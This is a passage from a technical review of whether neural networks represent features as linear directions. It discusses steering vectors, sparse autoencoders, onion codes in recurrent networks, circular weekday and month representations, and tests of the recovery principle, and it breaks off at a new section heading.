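The assumption about steering vectors can fail even when every feature is a direction. In the earlier example of steering with a probe vector, tennis has the direction $(1,0)$ and French has the direction $(1,1)$. Adding $(0,-1)$ therefore raises tennis by 1 and lowers French by 1. This steers the model towards tennis, even though the added vector is perpendicular to the tennis direction. Gradient descent selects a steering vector only for its effect on the output, so it doesn't favor $(1,0)$. The near-perpendicular vectors in Shukla's test could have arisen this way.

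The SAE can cause the same failure. Suppose the steering vector is exactly right, but the tennis atom has tilted away from its parent, sport, as the parent–child identity allows. Dozens of other atoms may then match the vector better than the tennis atom does. If the SAE has split tennis into players, tournaments and equipment, it has no latent for tennis as a whole. Labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian topics almost perfectly but whose automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

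Breaking down a steering vector is also an unusual task for an SAE. The encoder learned its thresholds from whole activations, but a steering vector is often the difference between two average activations, so it has a different length and lacks the part that all activations share. A vector that adds tennis and removes French has a negative French component, which non-negative latents cannot express. Comparing the vector directly with the dictionary's atoms would avoid the encoder but not the errors in the dictionary.

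Shukla reports that some steering vectors aligned with SAE latents, but mostly with latents for formatting and syntax. This could mean that the steering vectors picked up differences in format between the example texts, or that the SAE represents format better than meaning. A positive control would help separate these explanations. Researchers already have vectors they can use to both read and change the Othello network's representation of the board, so they could test whether an SAE trained on that network recovers the matching latents. If the SAE failed there too, a similar failure on Gemma would be weak evidence about whether concepts have directions.

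## Representations that are not single directions

A failed search is stronger evidence against the linear representation hypothesis when researchers can also show how the network stores the feature instead. The two best-known counterexamples are small recurrent networks that store the order of a sequence by size rather than direction, and language models that place the days of the week on a circle. A positive alternative and an intervention that works where the linear one fails still aren't quite enough to make a counterexample convincing. The Othello study by Li and colleagues had working non-linear probes and successful edits, yet the network turned out to represent the board linearly under different labels.

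### Storing order by size

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. A GRU reads one symbol at a time and stores what it has read in a single vector, which must contain every symbol and its position by the end of the sequence. The vectors had between 48 and 1,024 entries, and even the smallest network repeated 95% of sequences without a mistake.

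The team first expected each position to have its own linear subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the vector and assigned each rotated entry to at most one position. They then copied the entries for some positions from one sequence's vector into another's. If the hypothesis was right, the network would output the second sequence with the symbols at those positions replaced by the first sequence's. They also tested a second linear hypothesis, that each subspace stores a pair of neighbouring symbols. The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended sequence.

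| Entries in the vector | Linear, single symbols | Linear, pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Both linear hypotheses failed in the two smallest networks. The team then looked at the gates that control how much of each new symbol enters the vector. In a small network, these gates closed gradually and all together, so later symbols entered at a smaller scale. In simplified form, the vector for symbols $s_1, s_2, \dots$ is

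$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{e}(s_1)+\gamma\,\mathbf{e}(s_2)+\gamma^2\,\mathbf{e}(s_3)+\dots,$$

where $\mathbf{e}(s)$ is a fixed vector for symbol $s$ and $\gamma$ is less than 1. With $\gamma=½$, the sequence A, B, B becomes $\mathbf{e}(A)+¾\,\mathbf{e}(B)$. The network outputs the strongest symbol, A, receives it back as its next input and subtracts it. B is now the strongest, and after the network subtracts half of $\mathbf{e}(B)$, a quarter remains for the last position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

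No linear probe can read the second position from such a code. In a sequence of three symbols, each A or B, the strength of A is the sum of 1 if A is first, 0.5 if it is second and 0.25 if it is third. A is second when its strength is 0.5, 0.75, 1.5 or 1.75, and B is second when the strength of A is 0, 0.25, 1 or 1.25, so no single threshold separates the two cases. The strength of B adds no information, since the two strengths always total 1.75.

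However, changing the second symbol from A to B only requires adding $½(\mathbf{e}(B)-\mathbf{e}(A))$. The team learned an intervention of this kind, with a vector for each symbol and a scale that depends on the position. It worked 83% and 87% of the time in the smallest networks. When they fixed two of the settings that control how the scale changes with position, accuracy in the 64-entry network fell to 21%.

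The result is convincing partly because of a positive control, in which the linear method found separate subspaces in equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs. The method therefore works at that size, and small size alone cannot explain the onion code.

The alternative also had to be simple, because under mild conditions a researcher who allows any non-linear map can match any algorithm to any network, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves. In its experiments, interventions based on such maps worked almost perfectly even on networks with random weights. The onion intervention has much less freedom than an arbitrary non-linear map. For the 64-entry network, it has 2,176 adjustable numbers, compared with 4,096 entries in the rotation matrix of the failed linear method. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even rotations and other linear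 maps can fit spurious features, so restricting the map isn't a complete safeguard.

The onion intervention's success would also have proved little if the linear interventions had not failed, because it works 94% of the time even in the largest networks, where each position has its own subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works there because those networks also close their gates in order, which the intervention can reproduce.

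The onion code is more linear than it first appears, because in the simplified formula "B is second" always adds the same vector, $½\mathbf{e}(B)$. But "B is third" adds $¼\mathbf{e}(B)$, which points in the same direction. A dictionary with one atom per symbol would reconstruct every vector perfectly, and a researcher might take it for a success. Each latent would indicate that its symbol occurs, and its exact strength would encode the positions. The code is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every feature has its own direction, but not to the claim that activations are sparse sums of directions.

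### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. Any point on a circle has two coordinates, so a defender of the hypothesis could always describe the circle as two one-dimensional features. The team therefore needed a rule for when such a split is legitimate. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides it into parts $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ in one of two ways:

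- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b})$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The feature is a mixture, so that $\mathbf{b}$ is zero on some share of the inputs and the rest of the inputs form a separate group. Their example is a code in which every breed of dog has its own axis.

A feature that no rotation and shift can split in either way is irreducible. Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the team turned them into two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, where zero means independence. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fall in a narrow band around a line:

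$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf{f})=\max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\;P\Big(|\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f}+c)^2]}\Big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$, three equally common points in a triangle score 0.67, because a line can pass through two of them. Seven points evenly spaced around a circle score 0.29, and a continuous circle scores about 0.22. The index therefore clearly distinguishes a circle from a triangle, but barely distinguishes a continuous circle from seven isolated points.

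To find candidates, the team grouped SAE atoms by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. They found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and they do not know whether more exist.

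They then tested whether larger models use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144. The intervention had three steps:

1. Fit a linear probe that maps the activation at the word "Monday" to Monday's place on a circle.
2. Replace that place with another day's.
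3. Set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts.

In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane of the circle therefore contained nearly everything the model needed to know about the day. (GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.)

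The team compared the circle with larger parts of the activation but not with the best single direction, so the experiment does not show that a linear intervention fails. Their case against a single direction rests on the circular shape and on their definition of irreducibility, which describes the data more than the network. For example, Japan's cities lie along an arc, so their latitude and longitude are not independent under any rotation. A model could store and use the two coordinates separately, and the definition might still count them as one irreducible feature. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical.

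### Whether the space between the days means anything

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) later compared the circle with straight lines. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B. Such a curve is a feature manifold, a curve or surface along which a feature varies. They then moved the activation from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. As they moved along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

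The team measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model produces without intervention, so a lower score means more natural outputs. For days, the score was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. The curve had a similar advantage for months, letters and ages. But both paths begin and end at the same two activations, so straight-line steering turns Monday into Thursday equally well. It does worse only between those endpoints, which matters if the points there represent something.

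Models may not represent days of the week along a continuous curve. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the same kind of curve as Wurgaft and colleagues, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day's position on the curve and changed quickly between days.

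Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues saw the same movement, but clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather shifted it by a similar amount. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally long move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

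Prompts that expressed uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations moved towards the centre of the circle along one day's radius. When a prompt favoured two days equally, the average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when it named one day with certainty.

We would expect this pattern if each day were an ordinary feature with its own direction, its strength were the model's confidence, and the seven directions shared a plane. On this reading, the most famous circle in a language model is poor evidence against single directions. Isolated points are also reducible under the strict definition of Engels and colleagues, because a line through any two days contains two-sevenths of the inputs. The arrangement would still contradict the version of the hypothesis proposed by Peng and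 colleagues, whose uniqueness condition does not allow so many atoms in one plane when several features can be active at once.

Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model normally uses. Days are also discrete, so these findings may not apply to a continuous feature such as colour.

A model that represents months on a circle may not calculate by rotating around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August halfway around a circle of twelve months. When the team copied the model's internal representation of the sum from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts, the model output the sum in over 60% of cases, including some where the output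 was 100 too high, and never output a month.

This is consistent with the intervention by Engels and colleagues, who changed the day where the model reads it. That would change the answer whichever way the model adds. The model also represents the sum partly on circles, by its remainders after division by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, so 14 is at position 4 on both the circle of five and the circle of ten. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for these circles on ordinary addition and used them to steer answers about months, days and hours, though they had to make the change ten times its natural size. Their results weaken the claim that the model calculates on the weekday circle but support the broader claim that it uses features with more than one dimension.

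### How an SAE covers a curve

Suppose that a network does place a continuous feature on a circle, such as hue, which runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. An SAE has only straight atoms and non-negative latents. Four atoms, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every hue exactly with at most two active latents. If only one latent may be active, the SAE has to approximate each hue by the nearest atom, and it needs more atoms to do so well:

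| Atoms around the circle | Latents active at once | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | up to 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 82% |
| 8 | 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 1 | 99% |

When spare latents are available, the 20-atom solution is attractive because it halves the number of active latents while losing less than 1% of the variance. It also has a lower L1 penalty, which on a circle of radius 1 averages about 1.00λ, compared with about 1.27λ for the four-atom solution.

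In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call the four-atom kind of solution "capture", because a small, fixed group of atoms spans the whole feature manifold. They call the other kind "tiling" and distinguish two forms. In "shattering", different latents are active on different parts of the manifold. In "dilution", many overlapping latents are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

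A theorem shows that capture is possible if the right atoms exist, reconstruction is good enough and no two atoms are too similar. For a feature in a plane, the cosine between any two atoms must be below ⅓. The 20-atom solution breaks this condition because neighbouring atoms have a cosine of 0.95. The theorem therefore does not show that training will avoid tiling. It also assumes an ideal decoder instead of an SAE's one-step encoder.

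To test the theory, the team built synthetic activations in 128 dimensions from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with more, they became diluted. The team then trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and looked at features such as years, colours, temperatures and days. On average, reconstructing a manifold took far more latents than it had dimensions, which suggests dilution. Many latents covered only part of a range. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

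When an SAE tiles a manifold, with each latent covering only part of it, the method can appear to have failed. If hue lies on a circle, a researcher who looks for one latent that tracks it finds none, and the latents may also differ between training runs. Steering with one atom moves the activation off the circle instead of around it. Bhalla and colleagues argue that such mismatches could explain several negative findings about SAEs.

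The same dictionary can also look like a success. One latent responds to orange and another to yellow, and short descriptions predict well when each activates. The researcher may conclude that the network has 20 separate colour features, each with its own direction, and count the result as evidence for the hypothesis. Both conclusions are wrong if the network represents colour as a continuous circle.

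Researchers therefore have to study groups of latents. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, which works when latents that cover neighbouring parts of a manifold point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used a statistical model of which latents are active together. Latents that jointly span a manifold tend to be active at the same time, while latents that each cover a different part of it tend not to be. On three manifolds, with three latents for each, this model and a simpler measure of joint activity both grouped the latents more clearly than cosine similarity did.

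However, separate features can also exclude one another. A text in French is seldom also in German, so latents for languages could form a similar group even if each language had its own direction. To identify a manifold, a researcher also needs evidence that positions between the atoms occur and mean something. Gupta and colleagues looked for this evidence in the case of days.

### What SAEs leave unexplained

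The activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct may also contain clues. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the SAE's error into two parts. They fitted the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ that best predicts the error from the activation:

$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \underbrace{\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x})}_{\text{non-linear error}} .$$

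The linear part accounted for 15–72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was more predictable, and a linear probe usually explained 70–95% of its variance.

The linear part of the error is mostly evidence of a failed method. If the SAE has no feature for tennis, its error on a tennis text includes the tennis direction multiplied by its strength. If a linear probe can recover that strength, a matrix can predict this part of the error. As expected, such errors shrank as the SAE got wider and learned more features.

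The non-linear part of the SAE error is harder to explain. In middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs got wider, when L0 was fixed. New SAEs trained on each part of the error did modestly worse on the non-linear part. They left 59% of it unexplained, against 54% of the linear part, and the latents they learned from it were about five percentage points less interpretable. Putting either part back into the model improved its predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the non-linear error does matter to the model's predictions.

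Features that are not directions could produce this kind of error, but a few simple circles would not explain an error that stays constant as the SAE gets wider. In the hue example with eight atoms, a matrix can predict only about 5% of the variance of the error left by the tiled circle, even though the circle lies in a plane. But that error shrinks quickly as atoms are added, from 18% of the variance with four atoms to less than 1% with 20.

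An SAE can also leave non-linear error even when every feature is a direction. If its encoder outputs zero for tennis at strengths below ½, the error rises with the strength up to ½ and then drops to zero, which no linear function can match. Engels and colleagues tested the encoder by keeping the atoms and searching for a better code for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the non-linear part, so the one-step encoder is probably not the main cause. However, Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed in synthetic experiments that a better search helps little when the atoms are wrong.

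A limit on active latents is another possible cause. Many of the SAEs in the width comparison had an L0 of about 60, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated that an L0 of 200 to 250 would suit the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. An SAE that has to leave out most of the active features will have a large error however wide it is. The non-linear error fell when L0 increased, which is consistent with this explanation. Splitting the error in the same way on synthetic data, where every feature is a direction, would show how much of it the method can produce by itself.

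A linear function of an activation predicted its squared length almost perfectly, which seems to favour the hypothesis. If features are either absent or present at strength 1, and their directions are nearly perpendicular, the squared length is roughly the number of active features, which a linear function can compute. But a feature represented on a circle of fixed radius also adds a constant amount to the squared length whenever it is active, so this test can't rule out circles.

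### Which versions survive

The usual defence of the hypothesis is to fall back on the subspace version, which a circle satisfies because it lies in a plane. Engels and colleagues accept this. They explain in a footnote that their circles are "linear" in this sense, and that their objection is to the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Bhalla and colleagues write the broader version as

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{f}_i(m_i),$$

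where $S$ is the small set of active features and $\mathbf{f}_i(m_i)$ is a point on the manifold of feature $i$. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this is the original hypothesis.

The two counterexamples affect different claims:

| Claim | Continuous circle | Onion code |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature has its own direction | Fails, if the circle is one feature | Fails |
| Every feature has its own small subspace | Holds | Fails |
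| Activations are sparse sums of atoms | Holds, with four atoms per circle | Holds, with one atom per symbol |
| A linear function can read every feature | Holds for the coordinates, fails for the angle | Fails for the position of a symbol |

The claim about sparse sums holds in both cases, but the atoms do not correspond to the features. None of the four atoms represents hue, and none of the 30 symbol atoms represents a position. An SAE could find exactly these atoms and reconstruct every activation without giving a researcher a separate latent for each feature.

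The subspace version also becomes less informative as the subspaces grow. Lee and colleagues list spirals for numbers and for the periodic table among the known counterexamples to single directions. Feucht and colleagues could read a sum on cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. If the cycle of two needs one dimension and each of the others needs two, the sum occupies 11 dimensions. These could be described as a single 11-dimensional feature or as six smaller features, and the geometry alone is not enough to choose between the two descriptions.

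Only the onion code contradicts the subspace version, and it was found in small networks trained on an unusual task. The code suits a network that reads its memory in a fixed order, but not one that needs to look up any item at any time. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that researchers knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a variable non-linearly and uses it in that form. Csordás and colleagues think large models could still develop such codes, because they also have to fit many features into relatively few dimensions.

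## Testing what the hypothesis predicts

Circles and onion codes test the linear representation hypothesis one feature at a time. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues tested their version of it as a whole. They assumed that every activation is a sparse sum of atoms from one well-spread dictionary and proved what SAEs would then have to learn. They then checked whether SAEs trained on two real models learn it.

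Their uniqueness theorem covers only dictionaries that reconstruct every activation exactly, so it doesn't apply directly to trained SAEs. A second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small and reconstruct activations only approximately.

### Why an SAE should find the common features

Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. Rank all $M$ features by frequency, and let $T(m)$ be the total frequency of those outside the $m$ most common:

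$$T(m)=\sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)} ,$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest frequency. According to the recovery principle, an SAE with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

The SAE then has an atom close to the feature's direction, and the atom's latent is active on nearly the same inputs as the feature. The constant $C$ depends on how close a match one demands, but not on $m$ or $M$. The argument has four steps:

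1. A dictionary made of the $m$ most common true atoms would make errors only on inputs that contain an omitted feature. If $K$ features are active on each input, its average squared error is at most $K\,T(m)$.
2. The trained SAE's error is within a constant factor of the best possible, so it must be small too.
3. If tennis is far more common than all the omitted features together, the SAE cannot reconstruct many tennis texts badly. For most combinations of $K$ features that include tennis, the SAE must have $K$ atoms that span nearly the same subspace as the true ones.
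4. The subspaces for different combinations overlap only near the tennis direction, so one of the SAE's atoms must lie there.

The theorem assumes that exactly $K$ features are active on every input and that the SAE is allowed to use the same number. Within each combination of features that occurs, the features' strengths must vary over their whole range. For any two features, a fixed share of the inputs that contain one must lack the other. Training must also come close to the lowest possible loss.

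Peng and colleagues checked their theorems in the proof assistant Lean, but the guarantee is very weak. The constants in the proof give a $C$ above $10^{19}$ even when only two features are active at a time, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any undersized SAE that someone could actually train. The number of features the theorem covers also grows slowly with the number of latents, $m$. If frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, it grows as $\sqrt m$, so doubling it takes four times as many latents.

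Simulations gave better results than the theorem guarantees. Peng and colleagues generated data from 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time, and trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. In their central setting, about 95% of the latents in an SAE had a match in every larger one, judged by when the latents were active. These results indicate how large the effect described by the theorem might be.

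### Three predictions

The recovery principle leads to predictions that researchers can test without knowing the true features:

- **Size.** $T(m)$ shrinks as the dictionary grows, so a feature common enough for a small SAE to recover should appear in every larger one.
- **Data.** SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts.
- **Hierarchy.** A large enough SAE should have a latent for a parent feature, such as sport, and separate latents for its children.

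The hierarchy prediction requires a separate theorem because a child feature that never occurs without its parent violates one of the conditions. That theorem describes when the latents are active but not what their directions are.

These predictions contradict a common view of SAEs, that retraining produces different features and wider dictionaries keep splitting broad features into narrower ones. To test them, Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector so that related texts are close together. The models were Gemini-embedding-2, whose vectors have 3,072 entries, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, whose vectors have 4,096. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents.

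### Agreement across sizes and training sets

An atom counted as persistent if every larger SAE contained a partner whose cosine with it was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. Each atom could be the partner of only one other. The last column of the table shows how many atoms had a match in an SAE of the same size trained with a different random seed.

| Latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Shared between seeds, Gemini |
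|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 48% | 39% | 54% |

About 70% of the atoms in an SAE with 4,096 latents reappear in all five larger ones. Random directions in spaces this large typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so chance can't explain the matches. Comparing latents by their activity instead of their direction gave persistence rates of 60% (Gemini) and 66% (Nemotron).

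At 32,768 latents, persistence is much lower, but so is the agreement between seeds. An SAE of that size shares only 54% of its atoms with a copy retrained from a new seed, so the difference in size explains little of why persistence is only 48%. By contrast, at least 32% of the smallest SAE's atoms reappear with a new seed but are missing from at least one larger SAE. These atoms are probably mixtures that are necessary in a small dictionary but split up in a larger one.

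The theory also predicts that the latents that persist should be those for common features. At the three sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a latent's frequency predicted whether it persisted, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.92. This prediction is more specific than the one about the overall share, and it succeeded, but any method that learns from examples is likely to be more consistent about patterns it sees often.

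To test the data prediction, the team trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Any two SAEs for the same embedding model shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms. With principal component analysis (PCA) as a baseline, at most 15% of directions matched, and typically about 1%.

Some of the agreement in this comparison comes from shared training texts. One of the five collections contains all the texts in the other four, which come from dividing a set of 12 datasets in half in two different ways, so only two of the ten pairs of collections have no dataset in common. PCA is also an easy baseline to beat. When the data vary about equally along two directions, a small change in the texts can rotate the directions PCA chooses in that plane, and in typical data most of its thousands of directions are of this kind. Cluster centres from a method such as k-means would have been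 a harder baseline. The team trained k-means on the embeddings, but used it only to compare how the frequencies of clusters and latents change with size.

### Parents that disappear and return

Peng and colleagues tested the hierarchy prediction on categories with known parents and children: the first letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species from kingdom to genus. For each category, they chose the single latent and threshold that identified it best on half of the examples, then measured F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest in one of the two largest SAEs.

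Some parent features got worse before they got better. The table shows what share of words with each two-letter beginning activated the latent that best identified words beginning with "a" in Gemini's SAEs.

| Latents | Active at once | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", learned latents that each combine several true features. Suppose that pet, cat and dog are true features and every pet is a cat or a dog. An SAE with only one latent for this family learns a mixture of all three directions, which is active on every pet text. With two latents, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". These reconstruct the texts well, but neither is active on all pet texts, so the parent feature, pet, seems to have vanished. With three latents, the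 SAE can represent each feature separately, and the pet feature reappears.

A tight limit on active latents may also lead an SAE to learn the mixtures, even when it has enough latents for all three atoms. As with absorption, the mixtures use one fewer active latent on every cat text.

In the main experiment, the number of active latents rose with dictionary size. The SAEs used 32 active latents up to a size of 4,096, then 64, and finally 128 at the two largest sizes, which also had the best scores. With 128 active latents at every size, the dip for "a" disappeared. Looser sparsity therefore seems to explain the parent's return better than a larger dictionary does. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too low an L0 corrupts the atoms.

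It also makes the result less of a test, because the theory can explain a dip by too few latents or too few active latents, and the absence of a dip by enough of both. The evidence better supports the basic prediction that large SAEs represent parents and children at once. In Gemini's largest SAE, the team found 114,762 pairs of latents in which the narrower one is rarely active without the broader one, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Such pairs would have been hard to find if wide SAEs always replaced broad features with narrow ones.

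### What else could make dictionaries agree

The predictions could have failed, since persistence near zero would have counted against the theory. But the theory doesn't predict a specific amount of persistence, so 20% might have seemed a success too. A defender could also have blamed a low figure on the wrong number of active latents. The results are therefore less decisive than a test of an exact number would be. They support the theory only to the extent that the same agreement would be unlikely under other explanations.

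A representation with no true atoms could pass the main test. Suppose a network represents hue as a continuous circle. A small SAE covers the circle with four evenly spaced atoms, and a larger one covers it with eight. Each of the small SAE's atoms lies within 22.5 degrees of one of the larger SAE's, a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, wherever the small SAE's atoms fall. All four count as persistent, even though the circle has no preferred positions.

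Peng and colleagues also used a stricter rule, which rejects a pair if either atom has another partner above the threshold. The four atoms on the circle would fail this rule because each has at least two neighbours within 45 degrees in the larger SAE. The overlap between training sets hardly changed, at 25–57%, which is good evidence that curves covered by many closely spaced atoms are not the main source of those matches. However, if both SAEs covered the circle with only four atoms, most of the pairs would still pass the stricter rule.

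The team argues that curved arrangements are compatible with atomic features. They reconstructed the circular arrangement of dates in the Gemini embeddings using only the activity of 12 month-related latents, and reproduced a similar structure for colours with eight colour latents. But an SAE that tiled a continuous circle with 12 latents would allow the same reconstruction, so the result doesn't show whether the atomic features or the circle is more fundamental.

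Peng and colleagues' simulations all use data in which every feature is a direction, and their other controls vary the seed, the sparsity and the matching rule. It would help to add a non-linear control, in which researchers generate synthetic activations from circles, spheres and other curved features, train SAEs of the same nine sizes, and count persistent atoms in the same way. If persistence were again around 70%, the figure would not be evidence for atomic features, but a much lower figure would make the results on real embeddings considerably more persuasive.

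They do not report a control with a random network either. Heap and colleagues found that even an untrained network preserves some of the structure in its texts, such as common words and topics. Training SAEs on embeddings from a randomised model would show how much agreement comes from the texts alone. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment with a random GPT-2, stability between seeds collapsed, which suggests that agreement would fall here too. A fall would show that the agreement between SAEs reflects something the models learned, though not that it consists of directions.

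Comparing the two embedding models leaves a similar question open. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in Gemini's largest SAE had a counterpart in Nemotron's whose activity correlated with theirs at 0.7 or higher. Peng and colleagues suggest that sparse descriptions may push all models towards the same concepts. The simpler explanation is that both models learned to distinguish topics that are distinct in the texts, however they store them.

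All the SAEs are also TopK SAEs with the same kind of loss, so they may share errors that come from this design. The atoms that recur between seeds in the smallest SAE but do not persist are probably an example. Repeating the comparison between different types of SAE would reveal some of these errors, but not those common to every sparse method.

Finally, these results are for embeddings and may not hold for a language model's intermediate layers. An embedding is a model's final output and summarizes a whole text, and users normally compare embeddings by the angle between them. An intermediate layer holds a vector for each token, which later layers use in their computation. Nvidia also used the datasets these texts came from to fine-tune the Nemotron model, which may have made the structure of its embeddings unusually clear for these texts. Peng and colleagues call activations inside language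 models the natural next test. Earlier results on such activations give some reason for caution, since Paulo and Belrose's SAEs of 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M agreed less between seeds than the Gemini SAEs did, though under a stricter rule.

### Statistical tests of linearity

Other researchers have turned the hypothesis into a statistical test with a null hypothesis that the data can reject. Lee and colleagues found only two clear examples in their survey.

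In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, a network trained to classify them learns a representation that is a linear function of the factors behind the data. They tested this on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, using photographs that people had labelled for properties such as the size or position of the object. Linear decoders predicted these properties from the second-to-last layer significantly better than chance.

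The theorem predicts a linear function of the activation, but the test shows only that some linear information is present. If the weekdays were evenly spaced on a circle, the number of the day would pass the test with enough data, even though it is not such a function.

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, also predicted new cases. They first used canonical correlation analysis to find the combinations of attributes and of embedding entries that correlate most strongly. They then fitted a vector for each attribute, such as a person's gender, age or occupation, and added these vectors to predict the embeddings of attribute combinations they had left out. The embeddings fitted this additive pattern better than they did when the team randomly reassigned the attributes.

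Predicting withheld combinations, as in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' synthetic experiment, is a good test of whether embeddings are sums of directions. The random reassignment, however, is a weak baseline. Suppose the embedding is $(1,0,0)$ for a tennis text, $(0,1,0)$ for a French text and $(0,0,0)$ for a text with neither. A French text about tennis is at $(1,1,0.5)$, so the combination adds 0.5 in the third coordinate. The additive prediction is $(1,1,0)$, which has a cosine of 0.94 with the true embedding and is closer to it than to any of the other three. The prediction succeeds by the usual scores, although the representation isn't additive. A better comparison would add terms for pairs of attributes and measure how much the predictions improve.

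The two kinds of test also differ in which representations they treat as the same. Yao and colleagues argue that every such claim should specify this. Canonical correlations stay the same under any invertible linear map of the embeddings, but stretching a single dimension can change the cosines that Peng and colleagues used to match atoms.

Lee and colleagues argue that rejecting a null hypothesis, for example that embeddings follow a bell-shaped distribution in every direction, does not establish that the linear representation hypothesis is true. Choosing a null hypothesis also requires assuming how embeddings would look if the linear representation hypothesis were false, and researchers do not agree on this.

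### The same direction in a different conversation

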